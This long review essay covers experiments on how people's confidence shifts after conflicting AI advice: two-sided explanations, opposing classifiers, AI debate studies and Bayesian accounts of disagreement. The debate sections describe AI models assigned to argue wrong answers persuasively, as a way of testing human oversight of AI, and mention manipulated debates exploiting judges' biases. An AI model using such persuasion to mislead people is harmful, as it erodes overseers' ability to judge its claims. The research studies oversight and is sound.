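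Participants' confidence levels also don't suggest widespread indecision. Except among people who saw only the claims, average confidence was generally above 0.6 on the converted 0-to-1 scale (about 3.4 on the original 1-to-5 scale), even when participants were wrong. Si and colleagues consider this overconfident. As with the divided panels, an average above the midpoint could still include some people who had no idea.

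### An opposing argument from a second model

Reingold and colleagues kept the main model's verdict visible and used a second model that had reached the opposite one. Their 178 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers who had seen only a hotel's name and website wrote the fake ones. The explanations were highlighted words that could support a verdict but not prove it, with signs of a genuine review in orange and signs of a fake in blue.

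There were four groups of about 45 people. One group saw only the main model's verdict, and another saw the verdict with its supporting words. The other two, described earlier, saw either the second model's opposing explanation or the main model's evidence on both sides.

People who saw only the supporting words followed 60.6% of the main model's wrong verdicts. The opposing explanation reduced this to 49.1%, while mixed evidence from the main model reduced it only to 59.5%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between one explanation (59.3%) and opposing explanations (57.6%).

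Overall accuracy held steady, but there was still the same trade-off that Si and colleagues found. The published averages imply that people who saw one explanation followed the main model on about 73% of the 12 reviews it got right, compared with about 62% for people who saw opposing explanations. Per person, the opposing explanation prevented about 0.9 mistakes on the 8 reviews that the main model got wrong and caused about 1.3 on the other 12.

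People's willingness to follow the main model fell by about 11 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. They became more skeptical of it in general but no better at telling when to believe it.

The choice of reviews left little room for accuracy to change. Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so always following the main model would have given 60% accuracy, and always following the second model would have given 40%. These reviews were also harder than usual for the main model.

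The researchers later tested 45 more people without AI help, who got 61% of the reviews right. Their answers differed significantly from those of the opposing-explanations group on only one of the 20 reviews, about what chance would produce. People who had seen one explanation agreed with the main model much more. The later group was not part of the original randomization, so this comparison is weaker than the others, but it suggests that the two models' arguments roughly cancelled out and left people to judge for themselves. One participant described consulting the AI briefly and then deciding to "go with my own determination".

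This participant had reached a decision. A few others said they chose the verdict with more words highlighted, a simple rule that lets people choose without resolving the conflict between the explanations.

At the end, participants rated how much they had trusted the AI suggestions, from "not at all" to "a great deal". Trust was significantly lower in the group that saw opposing explanations, and many in that group commented that they distrusted the AI. But participants did not rate their confidence in their own answers. Someone who stops trusting two models that disagree may become less sure of an answer, or may feel comfortable ignoring both models.

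It is also unclear why the second model worked better than mixed evidence. People who saw the second model got an opposing verdict as well as an opposing explanation, and no group saw two opposing verdicts without explanations. The opposing verdict may account for most of the difference. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with film reviews, second opinions reduced overreliance even without explanations.

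### Later experiments

Both experiments date from 2023. Si and colleagues used an early version of ChatGPT, and Reingold and colleagues used even simpler classifiers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Si and colleagues to support the idea that highlighting an AI's inconsistencies can reduce overreliance. But newer models may produce fewer obvious inconsistencies, and a model that followed instructions more faithfully would not give the same answer twice when asked to argue both sides.

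Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether reading both sides first would stop people from deferring to a chatbot. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few people know all four subjects well. The AI's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

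Participants first gave an answer and a probability that it was correct. Half of them then read an argument for each answer. Everyone then questioned the AI freely and gave a final answer and probability. According to the paper, GPT-4 wrote the arguments and GPT-3.5 generated the chat responses, both in 2023 versions.

Both groups moved toward the AI's answer, but people who had read the two arguments moved less. On average, the odds they gave to the AI's answer roughly tripled, while the other group's odds rose about fivefold. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% after reading the two arguments, compared with about 83% in the other group. Because participants stated probabilities, this is better evidence about belief than a rating from 1 to 5. The arguments weakened people's confidence in the AI's answer, but the typical reader still leaned clearly toward it.

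Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Final answers were right 73% of the time with the arguments and 69% without them, compared with 75% for the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. Unlike Si and colleagues, they found no matching loss of accuracy when the AI was right. One possible reason is that their participants could question the AI about the arguments, while Si and colleagues' participants had to choose between two fixed paragraphs.

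The people who had read the arguments nevertheless had worse Brier scores, by 0.046 points on average. Recchia and colleagues think this is because the other group had more confidence in the AI, which was right three times out of four. They add that the difference might not appear with a less accurate AI.

Unlike a choice between two answers, a probability slider can record indecision. But the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the participant gave the right option more than 50%, so they grouped people who ended at exactly 50% with people who firmly believed the wrong option. The average shifts don't show how many people ended up in the middle either.

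The chats contain some clues about how people came to doubt the AI. In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the AI's answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI had supported the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants drew contradictory statements out of the AI, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or did both. The contradictions generally left them with low confidence in the AI's answer, but they still reached a verdict.

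An experiment with a more recent model found less benefit when the AI was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small model, had low confidence. The questions came from tasks such as answering expert-level questions, understanding long texts and detecting deception. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and then gave their own answer. This differs slightly from a two-sided explanation, because many questions had more than two possible answers and both suggestions could be wrong.

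Without help, people answered 28.4% of the 122 test questions correctly. With the two suggestions, they answered 38.3% correctly, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from the 46 questions on which the model's main answer was right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, or about 8 questions. On the 76 questions that the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, or about 4 questions, which could be chance. The comparison group had no AI help, so the experiment doesn't show whether two suggestions are better than one.

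Xu and colleagues also found in individual responses that people tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious tasks, some used a suggestion as a shortcut without checking it. Readers who discount the second argument will seldom feel torn, so the order of an AI's arguments may affect how much doubt readers feel.

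## Does watching two AIs debate help people reach a verdict?

People who watch two AIs debate usually end up more confident than they began, and in most experiments they also choose the right answer more often. Few experiments show whether anyone stayed undecided, because most didn't let people say so.

Each side in a debate can answer the other, unlike in a two-sided explanation. Si and colleagues' readers had two fixed paragraphs about Neptune that did not address each other's mistakes. In a debate, the AI arguing against the claim could have pointed out that 14 moons is more than 13.

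### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't find the truth alone might recognise it after two equally capable AIs attacked each other's arguments.

The experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters were people in some debates and GPT-4 in others, and only they could read the story. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, which the researchers assigned to the debaters at random. The judge began by stating a probability for each answer. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns with the judge. A debater had 750 characters per turn, including up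 to 250 characters of quotation, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. On every turn, the judge stated a new probability and chose whether to continue.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions one AI that argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time. Ordinary chatbots are right more often than that, so a result in favour of debate doesn't show that people would do better with two arguing AIs than with one trying to be accurate.

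### Judges who stayed close to 50%

In 91% of the debates and consultancies in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, as they hadn't read the story and had little reason to prefer either answer. In the AI debates, many of their later probabilities were still between 50% and 60%. This is the closest that research on debate comes to recording people staying undecided. But these probabilities come from every turn, including those of judges who later reached a firm verdict, so they don't show how many people were undecided at the end.

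A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 each time they chose to continue. Before that penalty, a judge who says 50% scores −1, one who gives the right answer 90% scores about −0.15, and one who gives the wrong answer 90% scores about −3.3. The average score in the 87 AI debates was −1.20, which is worse than the −1 a judge would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

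The penalty for continuing explains less than 0.2 of the shortfall, since the AI debates lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Without it, the judges scored about as well as someone who always said 50%. Yet they favoured the right answer in 78% of the AI debates, and if they had given their favoured answer a probability of 78% each time, they would have averaged −0.76 before the penalty. Confident mistakes must have cancelled much of the benefit of what they learned. Judges who gave probabilities above 90% were consistently overconfident, while others stayed near 50%.

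Judges may have hovered more because evidence was lacking than because strong arguments clashed. GPT-4 was a poor debater. The two AIs together quoted about 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. On a scale of 1 to 5, judges rated how well the AIs answered their opponents' arguments at 1.6, compared with 2.5 for people. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time and averaged −0.89. Judges were no more accurate after AI debates than after AI consultancies, when they were right 80% of the time.

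Indecision was not the judges' main problem in the human debates. In about a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to correct them.

### Accuracy against coverage

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden story with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and was then used again to pick the most persuasive one. After three rounds, human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The 21 judges had completed training, and the researchers had chosen them from a group of 30 because they agreed with the others and explained their decisions well.

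These judges were underconfident after debates. To see how useful their confidence was, the researchers discarded every verdict below a minimum confidence and calculated the accuracy of the rest. They repeated this with higher and higher minimums, then plotted accuracy against coverage, the share of verdicts that remained. Accuracy rises as coverage falls if confident judges are right more often than hesitant ones, and stays flat if confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

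When judges read a finished debate, about 88% of their verdicts were right. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of them, and 94% of those were right. Out of 100 verdicts, this minimum would keep about 61 of the 88 right ones and discard the other 27, along with about 8 wrong ones. The discarded verdicts were therefore right about 77% of the time, although the judges had said they were less than 75% sure of them.

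The judges' doubts were informative, but the judges were underconfident. They rated their confidence in their chosen answer on a scale from 55% to 95%, so even a judge who thought the two answers equally likely had to favor one.

Partway through the project, 16 of the judges filled in a questionnaire. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Three-quarters found debates easier to judge than consultancies.

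*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which included deliberately manipulated debates, found that judges' confidence did not track their accuracy. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People already have beliefs about many of the questions they put to AI, unlike questions about an unfamiliar short story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States as judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had skeptical ones, such as that the virus is man-made and that masks don't work. They judged claims such as "men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus." Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing web sources, and the judge could question either one.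 Judges answered "true" or "false" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate.

There were 448 sessions of each procedure:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Judges' initial scores were slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Debate improved their scores to slightly better than 0.25, while consultancy made them much worse. Judges were overconfident after both, especially when they rated their confidence above 80. The scores are approximate because they were calculated by treating confidence ratings as probabilities.

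All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection, and the practice judges got from the consultancies, may account for some of debate's advantage. Before seeing the arguments, judges were similarly accurate in both procedures, but the more thoughtful ones might still have been better at weighing the arguments.

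Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided this problem by having each person judge only once. Across five experiments, they collected 507 human judgments about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn, and judges read the finished debate.

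In the main debate experiment, the number of judges who were right rose from 38 to 53 of 92 (41.3% to 57.6%). In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 41 to 39 of 80. The rise with debate was statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and did not end clearly above it. It started low partly by design, because about half the judges held a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the wrong answers fitted those beliefs.

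The 45 judges with a false general belief improved the most, from 9 right answers to 20, but most were still wrong. Yet their average confidence rose from 61 to 70 out of 100. Debate had helped them settle on a verdict more firmly than the evidence justified. Judges who were less confident at the start gained about four percentage points more in accuracy than the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

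Judges' confidence was still somewhat related to their accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study. Debate judges in two of the experiments were right 61.3% of the time overall. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but they made up just 27.6% of the total. The rest were right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. The most confident quarter or so of these verdicts were right about as often as the least confident third in Khan and colleagues' results.

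### Who became more confident?

Debate led fewer people to change their answers than consultancy did. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 23 of the 92 debate judges switched, 19 to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. With consultancy, 34 of 80 switched, 16 to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern among people with mainstream views, who switched in 24% of debates and 38% of consultancies. Skeptics switched in 28% of debates and 35% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

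Debate mainly helped people keep their right answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's right answer about COVID-19, the judge abandoned it about half the time. With debate, judges abandoned between 12% and 20% of their right answers, depending on how confident they had been.

Keeping an answer can be a sign of indecision, as it may have been for some people who saw a panel split 3–2. After debates, however, the people who kept their answers generally seem to have become more sure of them. Rahman and colleagues compared changes in confidence between the two procedures and highlighted two groups, both of which had kept their answers:

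| Judges who kept their answer | Change after debate | Change after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical views, answer right | +16.7 | +10.4 |
| Mainstream views, answer wrong | +9.9 | +20.0 |

They conclude that debate raised confidence substantially only when people held on to a right answer. This suggests that confidence changed less among people who switched answers, who may have been less sure of their new ones. Even people who kept a wrong answer became somewhat more confident after hearing the case against it.

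Carro and colleagues report only the average confidence of all judges, which rose from 58.2 to 67.9 after debate. Three-quarters of the judges kept their answers, so those judges very probably became more confident too. If their confidence hadn't changed, the confidence of the judges who switched would have had to rise by about 39 points on average, almost to the top of the scale for a typical judge.

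Consultancy raised average confidence more, from 57.4 to 73.4, but did not improve accuracy. An opposing argument may therefore limit the rise in confidence, much as reading both sides first did in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. But Carro and colleagues' consultancy judges chatted with the AI while their debate judges only read a transcript, and conversation itself may make people more confident.

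The added confidence may not extend far beyond the question under debate. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same general topic. Their average confidence was only four points higher than on their first question, which was not a significant change.

None of these averages shows how many people ended up torn between the two answers.

### Combining several judges

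Hesitant people can reach a verdict by voting. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and took the majority's answer as the group's. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the latter figure to 65.3%, which is only two more groups.

Khan and colleagues gained more from pooling verdicts because their judges were more accurate to begin with. When they combined the verdicts of up to six judges, weighted by confidence, accuracy after debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

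Three voters choosing between two answers always produce a majority, even if all three are guessing. Voting therefore gives the group a verdict without resolving its members' doubts.

Discussing a debate, by contrast, made people more confident in their verdicts but no more accurate. In another of Carro and colleagues' experiments, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed the debate with two AI models, their confidence rose from 71 to 76 and their accuracy did not change significantly.

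### Why are some judges underconfident and others overconfident?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Questions about | Right before AI debate | Right after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Hidden stories | About 50% | 78% | Too high above 90% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 60% (separate judgments) | 88% | Too low |
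| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 63% | 70% | Too high |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 41% | 58% | Too high, if ratings are probabilities |

The most important difference is probably that the story was hidden from the judges. Judges who see only a few quotations know that most of the text is missing, so they have good reason to be cautious. But they are often right, because verified quotations are strong evidence. Judges of claims about COVID-19 or supersonic aircraft had no comparable way to tell which of the AIs' statements were accurate, and were right less often as a result.

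The difference in accuracy by itself affects how overconfident people can be. People who are right 88% of the time can be overconfident by at most 12 points on average, while people who are right 58% of the time can be overconfident by as much as 42. One group could be overconfident and another underconfident even if both felt equally sure. Carro and colleagues' judges had an average confidence of 68, which would have been too low for judges as accurate as Khan and colleagues'.

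Prior beliefs probably add to the problem. People who think they already know something about a topic can fit new arguments into what they believe, and some become more confident in a mistake. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges with false general beliefs became more confident in their mistakes on average. But no experiment has compared judges with and without prior beliefs on the same questions, so the effect of those beliefs is hard to separate from the effect of the hidden text.

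Khan and colleagues' judges could not report more than 95% confidence, and a cap like that hides some overconfidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges of human debates were underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they claimed at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time.

Interaction with the debaters seems to explain less of the difference in judges' confidence. Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a transcript, and they were underconfident either way. Judges were overconfident in Rahman and colleagues' study, where they could ask questions, and apparently also in Carro and colleagues' study, where they could not.

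The number of rounds can't explain why the results of these three experiments differ, because each had three rounds. Longer debates might still affect confidence, but Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with AI judges, whose accuracy did not improve with more rounds.

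## Why does disagreement lower confidence?

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) examined 143 studies, most of them laboratory experiments with human advisers. It found that advice generally raised people's confidence, sometimes without making them more accurate, but could lower it when the advisers disagreed or were unsure themselves.

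Losing some confidence after a disagreement is often reasonable, though not simply because opposing votes cancel out. People also seem to dislike conflict itself, even when it doesn't leave them less informed.

### How votes cancel out

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Each adviser is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true, and their mistakes are independent, so one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. An adviser is then 7/3 times as likely to say A when A is true as when B is true.

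Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, works neatly with odds. The odds on A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so 50% means odds of 1 and 70% means odds of 7/3. Each vote for A multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each vote for B divides them by 7/3. Logarithms turn this into addition and subtraction:

log odds after = log odds before + (votes for A − votes for B) × log(7/3)

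Only the margin matters. For someone who starts with no opinion, the results are:

| Vote | Margin | Odds on the majority's answer | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0 | 1 | 50% (no majority) |
| 2–1 or 3–2 | 1 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 3–0 or 4–1 | 3 | 12.7 | 93% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 69.2 | 99% |

A 1–1 split between explanations returns people to their starting belief. Someone who was 65% sure is 65% sure again and still has an answer, but someone who had no opinion is back at 50% and has to guess if forced to choose.

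The votes cancel only if the advisers are equally reliable. If an AI that is right 90% of the time answers A and one that is right 60% of the time answers B, the odds on A are 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The arguments in a two-sided explanation don't count as votes, because the AI was told to write both sides.

Cancellation explains why a near-even split adds little confidence, but not why average confidence falls below its starting level. Someone who is 65% sure of an answer and then sees five advisers split 3–2 should become 81% sure if the majority agrees. If the majority disagrees, they should switch and be 56% sure of the new answer. The majority will agree 56% of the time, so the person's confidence should average 70%, five points higher than before.

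In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, average confidence fell after 3–2 splits. A 4–1 vote has the same margin as a 3–0 vote, but it raised confidence by at most 0.22 points, while a 3–0 vote raised it by at least 0.40. Although different people saw the three-AI and five-AI panels, the gap suggests that a dissenting AI lowers confidence more than its single vote justifies.

### Disagreement can reveal a hard question

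The calculation above treats every question as equally hard. If questions vary in difficulty, disagreement is also evidence that this one is hard, which should make a person less sure of their own answer.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each adviser is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, which still averages 70%. A person working alone is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. If they can't tell the two kinds apart, they should be 65% sure of every answer.

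Five advisers will split 3–2 on about 8% of the easy questions and 62.5% of the hard ones, so after a 3–2 split there is an 89% chance that the question is hard. That alone should reduce the person's confidence in their own answer from 65% to about 53%. Which side the majority takes makes little further difference. If the majority agrees with them, they should be 58% sure, still below their original 65%. If it disagrees, they should be 51% sure of the majority's answer.

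This table shows how confident the person should be on average after each vote, having started at 65%:

| Vote | All questions equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 76% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 55% |

The right-hand column resembles the pattern in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task. The example's numbers are invented, but they show that an ideal reasoner can lose confidence after a disagreement without being confused.

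Disagreement can lower confidence this way only if the questions that divide the AIs are also hard for people. The income task gives some evidence that they are. When all three AIs in a panel agreed, their advice did not improve people's accuracy, probably because people were already getting most of those cases right.

The person must also not have noticed the difficulty already, because someone who knows that a question is hard has already lowered their confidence and learns nothing new from a split. Before seeing any advice, participants were less confident in the 3–2 cases on the income and dating tasks, but not on the reoffending task. If hidden difficulty were the whole explanation, confidence should have fallen furthest on the reoffending task. It fell further on the income task, so something else probably lowered it too.

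### Doubting the advisers

Two AIs that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right. How much this should lower a person's trust depends on how often that person expected them to disagree. Two independent AIs that are each right 70% of the time will disagree on 42% of such questions, so someone who knows their record learns little about them from one more disagreement.

Someone who doesn't know two AIs' track records can learn a lot about their accuracy from a single disagreement. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that both AIs are excellent, being right 95% of the time, or that both are mediocre, being right 60% of the time. Excellent AIs would disagree on 9.5% of questions and mediocre ones on 48%, so one disagreement should raise the person's estimate that the AIs are mediocre from 50% to 83%.

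People seem to lose some trust in AI when they see conflicting information. Conflicting passages slightly lowered readers' ratings of the fictional assistant Infomigo, and participants in the hotel-review experiment trusted the AI suggestions less after seeing opposing explanations.

But distrust of the advisers shouldn't make people doubt an answer they reached alone. Someone who decides the AIs are useless can ignore them and return to their original confidence. Distrust causes a loss only when the confidence came from an AI. A person with no opinion might ask one chatbot, become 70% sure, ask another that disagrees, and drop back to 50%. They are no less sure than when they began, though it may not feel that way. The usual experiment misses this fall if it measures confidence only before the first piece of advice and after the last.

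### Why conflict can be worse than vagueness

People may lose more trust in advisers who contradict each other than in advisers who are vague. In *Conflict Aversion*, Smithson (1999) compared two situations that should leave a person equally well informed. In one, two equally believable sources give ambiguous messages that agree; in the other, their messages conflict. For example, two weather forecasters might both say it may or may not rain, or one might say it will rain and the other that it won't.

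Across three studies, people generally preferred the ambiguous sources, and they judged the conflicting ones less credible. Smithson calls the preference conflict aversion.

People strongly avoided conflict when the sources were discussing a good outcome, but were almost evenly divided when the outcome was bad. They preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely, perhaps because a source that contradicts bad news leaves some hope. Framing the outcome as good or bad did not affect how credible the sources seemed. People could therefore prefer conflicting sources and still trust them less because they disagreed.

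Smithson suggests two reasons for conflict aversion. One is a rule of thumb that sources who disagree may not be trustworthy. The other is that a person who hears conflicting messages has to disagree with at least one source. If both sources are vague, the person can agree with both and only has to tolerate the uncertainty.

When two AIs give opposite answers, people have to disagree with at least one of them whatever they choose, which may help explain why their confidence falls. In the medical diagnosis experiment in *What's the Difference?*, a single AI that contradicted people barely lowered their confidence. Many of them switched to its diagnosis, which put them back in agreement with their only adviser.

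*Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* reports related evidence about single advisers. Participants' confidence averaged 70 when their decision matched the advice and 55.6 when it didn't. The adviser's trustworthiness made almost no difference, with averages of 62.6 for trustworthy advisers and 62.9 for untrustworthy ones. Participants were thus less confident when they went against advice, even when they had good reason to ignore the adviser. The comparison can't show that disagreeing caused the lower confidence, though, because participants chose when to go against the advice.

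Smithson's studies measured which sources people preferred and how credible they found them, so they don't show how sure people would have been of a decision. People can also dislike conflicting information without being indecisive. For example, someone might find two contradictory forecasts unpleasant and still take an umbrella without hesitation.

### Confidence and the spread of opinions

Other research examines how people combine several forecasts into one. *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions* (Budescu and Rantilla, 2000) develops a mathematical model of a person who receives probability forecasts from several equally good experts. *Confidence in Aggregation of Opinions from Multiple Sources* (Budescu, 2010) bases the model on the principles that people average the forecasts they receive and are less confident in the result when they perceive more variance in it.

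For example, suppose three experts put the chance of a recession at 60%, 70% and 80%, and another three put it at 40%, 70% and 100%. Both sets average 70%, but the second is more spread out, so the model predicts less confidence in it.

In the model, confidence depends on the range of opinions, the number of experts, how much information they have in total, what share of it each expert has, and how much their information overlaps. Two experiments by Budescu and Rantilla supported the model's main predictions about which conditions would produce more or less confidence. Budescu's later chapter draws on four experiments, including some in which the advisers differed in accuracy or in how well informed they were.

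If two experts with independent evidence each say 70%, and the starting belief was 50%, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of about 84%. Someone who averages the two estimates stays at 70%, but may become more confident in that number because the experts agree. Budescu's model therefore separates the estimate from how firmly a person holds it, while a confidence rating from 0 to 6 can mix the two.

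The model could also explain why confidence might fall below its starting level. Before hearing any advice, people have only their own opinion, so they see no disagreement. Five more opinions give them more information but may also show them how much opinions can differ. If people base their confidence on the differences they see, they may feel less sure even though they know more. This explanation extends the model, and testing it would require an experiment with confidence ratings before and after each opinion.

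### When advisers share their mistakes

Advisers often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes an analysis by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler that converts a group of correlated experts into an equivalent number of independent ones. For J experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than two.

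AI advisers are likely to make correlated errors. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of questions. All the trees for a task came from a collection trained on the same 500 cases. The three chat agents in Lee and Lee's experiment all ran on GPT-4o.

Disagreement can be hard to interpret when chatbots share mistakes. Suppose three of five chatbots run on the same model and always give the same answer, while the other two are independent. If the three give one answer and the other two give another, there is effectively one vote against two. If each chatbot is right 70% of the time, the minority's answer has a 70% chance of being right. A person who suspects that some of the chatbots are near-copies, but doesn't know which, can't be sure which answer the vote supports.

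When advisers agree, people don't necessarily allow for the sources those advisers share. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, point out that advisers who use the same database should provide less information than independent ones, but will also agree more, which should make people more confident. If agreement raises confidence too much, the contrast with disagreement could look bigger than it should.

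The same paper criticizes an earlier experiment by Ilan Yaniv and colleagues, which compared independent and interdependent advice, because another feature of the advice varied along with interdependence. As the title of Wanzel and colleagues' paper suggests, it is important to separate agreement among advisers from how close their advice is to the person's own opinion. People may gain confidence from hearing their own opinion repeated, whether or not they care about consensus.

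AI panels raise a similar problem. When a panel splits on a yes-or-no question, at least one AI always contradicts the person's first answer, so a fall in confidence could come from the AIs disagreeing with one another or with the person. Tsuchiya and Baba's averages can't distinguish between these causes because they combine people whose first answer matched the majority with people whose answer didn't.

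*A quick confidence heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends basing confidence on how far an estimate is from the average of other informed opinions and on how widely those opinions vary. If someone estimates 80 and the average is 60, the gap is four standard deviations when the standard deviation is 5, but only one when it is 20. By this reasoning, disagreeing with others is less worrying when they also disagree with each other. Their disagreement isn't entirely reassuring, though, because it may mean that the question is hard.

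### Two meanings of cognitive conflict

Researchers often say that conflicting advice causes "cognitive conflict", but they use the term for two different things.

In research on advice and judgment, cognitive conflict usually means a disagreement between people. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, trace this use to a theory that Kenneth Hammond proposed in 1965. Hammond was interested in people who disagree because they judge a situation differently, rather than because they want different things. *When disagreement facilitates performance in judgment tasks* (1982) likewise defines cognitive conflict as a disagreement about interpretation between parties who have the same information. The disagreements between Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs fit this definition well, since the AIs all saw the same profile but could weigh a person's age, education or job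 differently.

This kind of disagreement need not be harmful. In the 1982 experiment, it helped people adjust their judgments appropriately in some situations but not in others.

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, brought the term "cognitive conflict" to judge-advisor experiments, where it means disagreement among the advisers. Judges who had to rely almost entirely on their advisers' recommendations could become overconfident. More confident advisers were also more persuasive, and Sah and colleagues (2013) found the same result in several early studies of advice.

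An adviser's confidence gives people a simple way to settle a disagreement, and in those early studies it was often a good guide to accuracy. It is less useful when two AI explanations sound equally confident, as the two paragraphs about Neptune did. People who would normally side with the more confident adviser may then have no basis for choosing.

In cognitive psychology and neuroscience, by contrast, the conflict is inside one person's mind. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues set out an influential theory of this kind of conflict in 2001. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink color. The habit of reading competes with the instruction, so "red" and "blue" are both active as possible responses. According to the theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, detects this competition and signals a need for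 more careful control, a process called conflict monitoring.

In the theory's computer models, conflict is greatest when both responses are strong, because it depends roughly on the product of their activation levels. If one response has an activation of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the product is 0.09. If both are at 0.5 it is 0.25, and if both are at 0.8 it is 0.64.

Under Bayes' rule, an ideal reasoner ends up at 50% whether the two arguments that cancel out are weak or strong. If conflict monitoring applies to explanations, though, the strong arguments should produce more inner conflict. That would fit Smithson's finding that people dislike clear contradictions more than vagueness. But the theory of conflict monitoring grew out of quick, simple tasks, and reading two paragraphs about Neptune is much slower.

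### Doubt without a better answer

In an experiment published in 2013, Wim De Neys and colleagues used a well-known puzzle to study whether people notice inner conflict when they reason. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 by itself. The right answer is 5 cents.

The researchers also gave people a similar problem in which the quick answer was correct. People who got the original puzzle wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easier version. They seemed to sense that something was wrong, which the researchers call conflict detection. Later experiments suggest that not everyone has this sense of doubt.

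People who notice a conflict between two AI explanations may feel a similar doubt without being able to say which explanation is wrong. That doubt could lower their confidence even if they never think about vote counts or the difficulty of the question. But people who got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong still gave an answer, and their lower confidence is not evidence that they were undecided.

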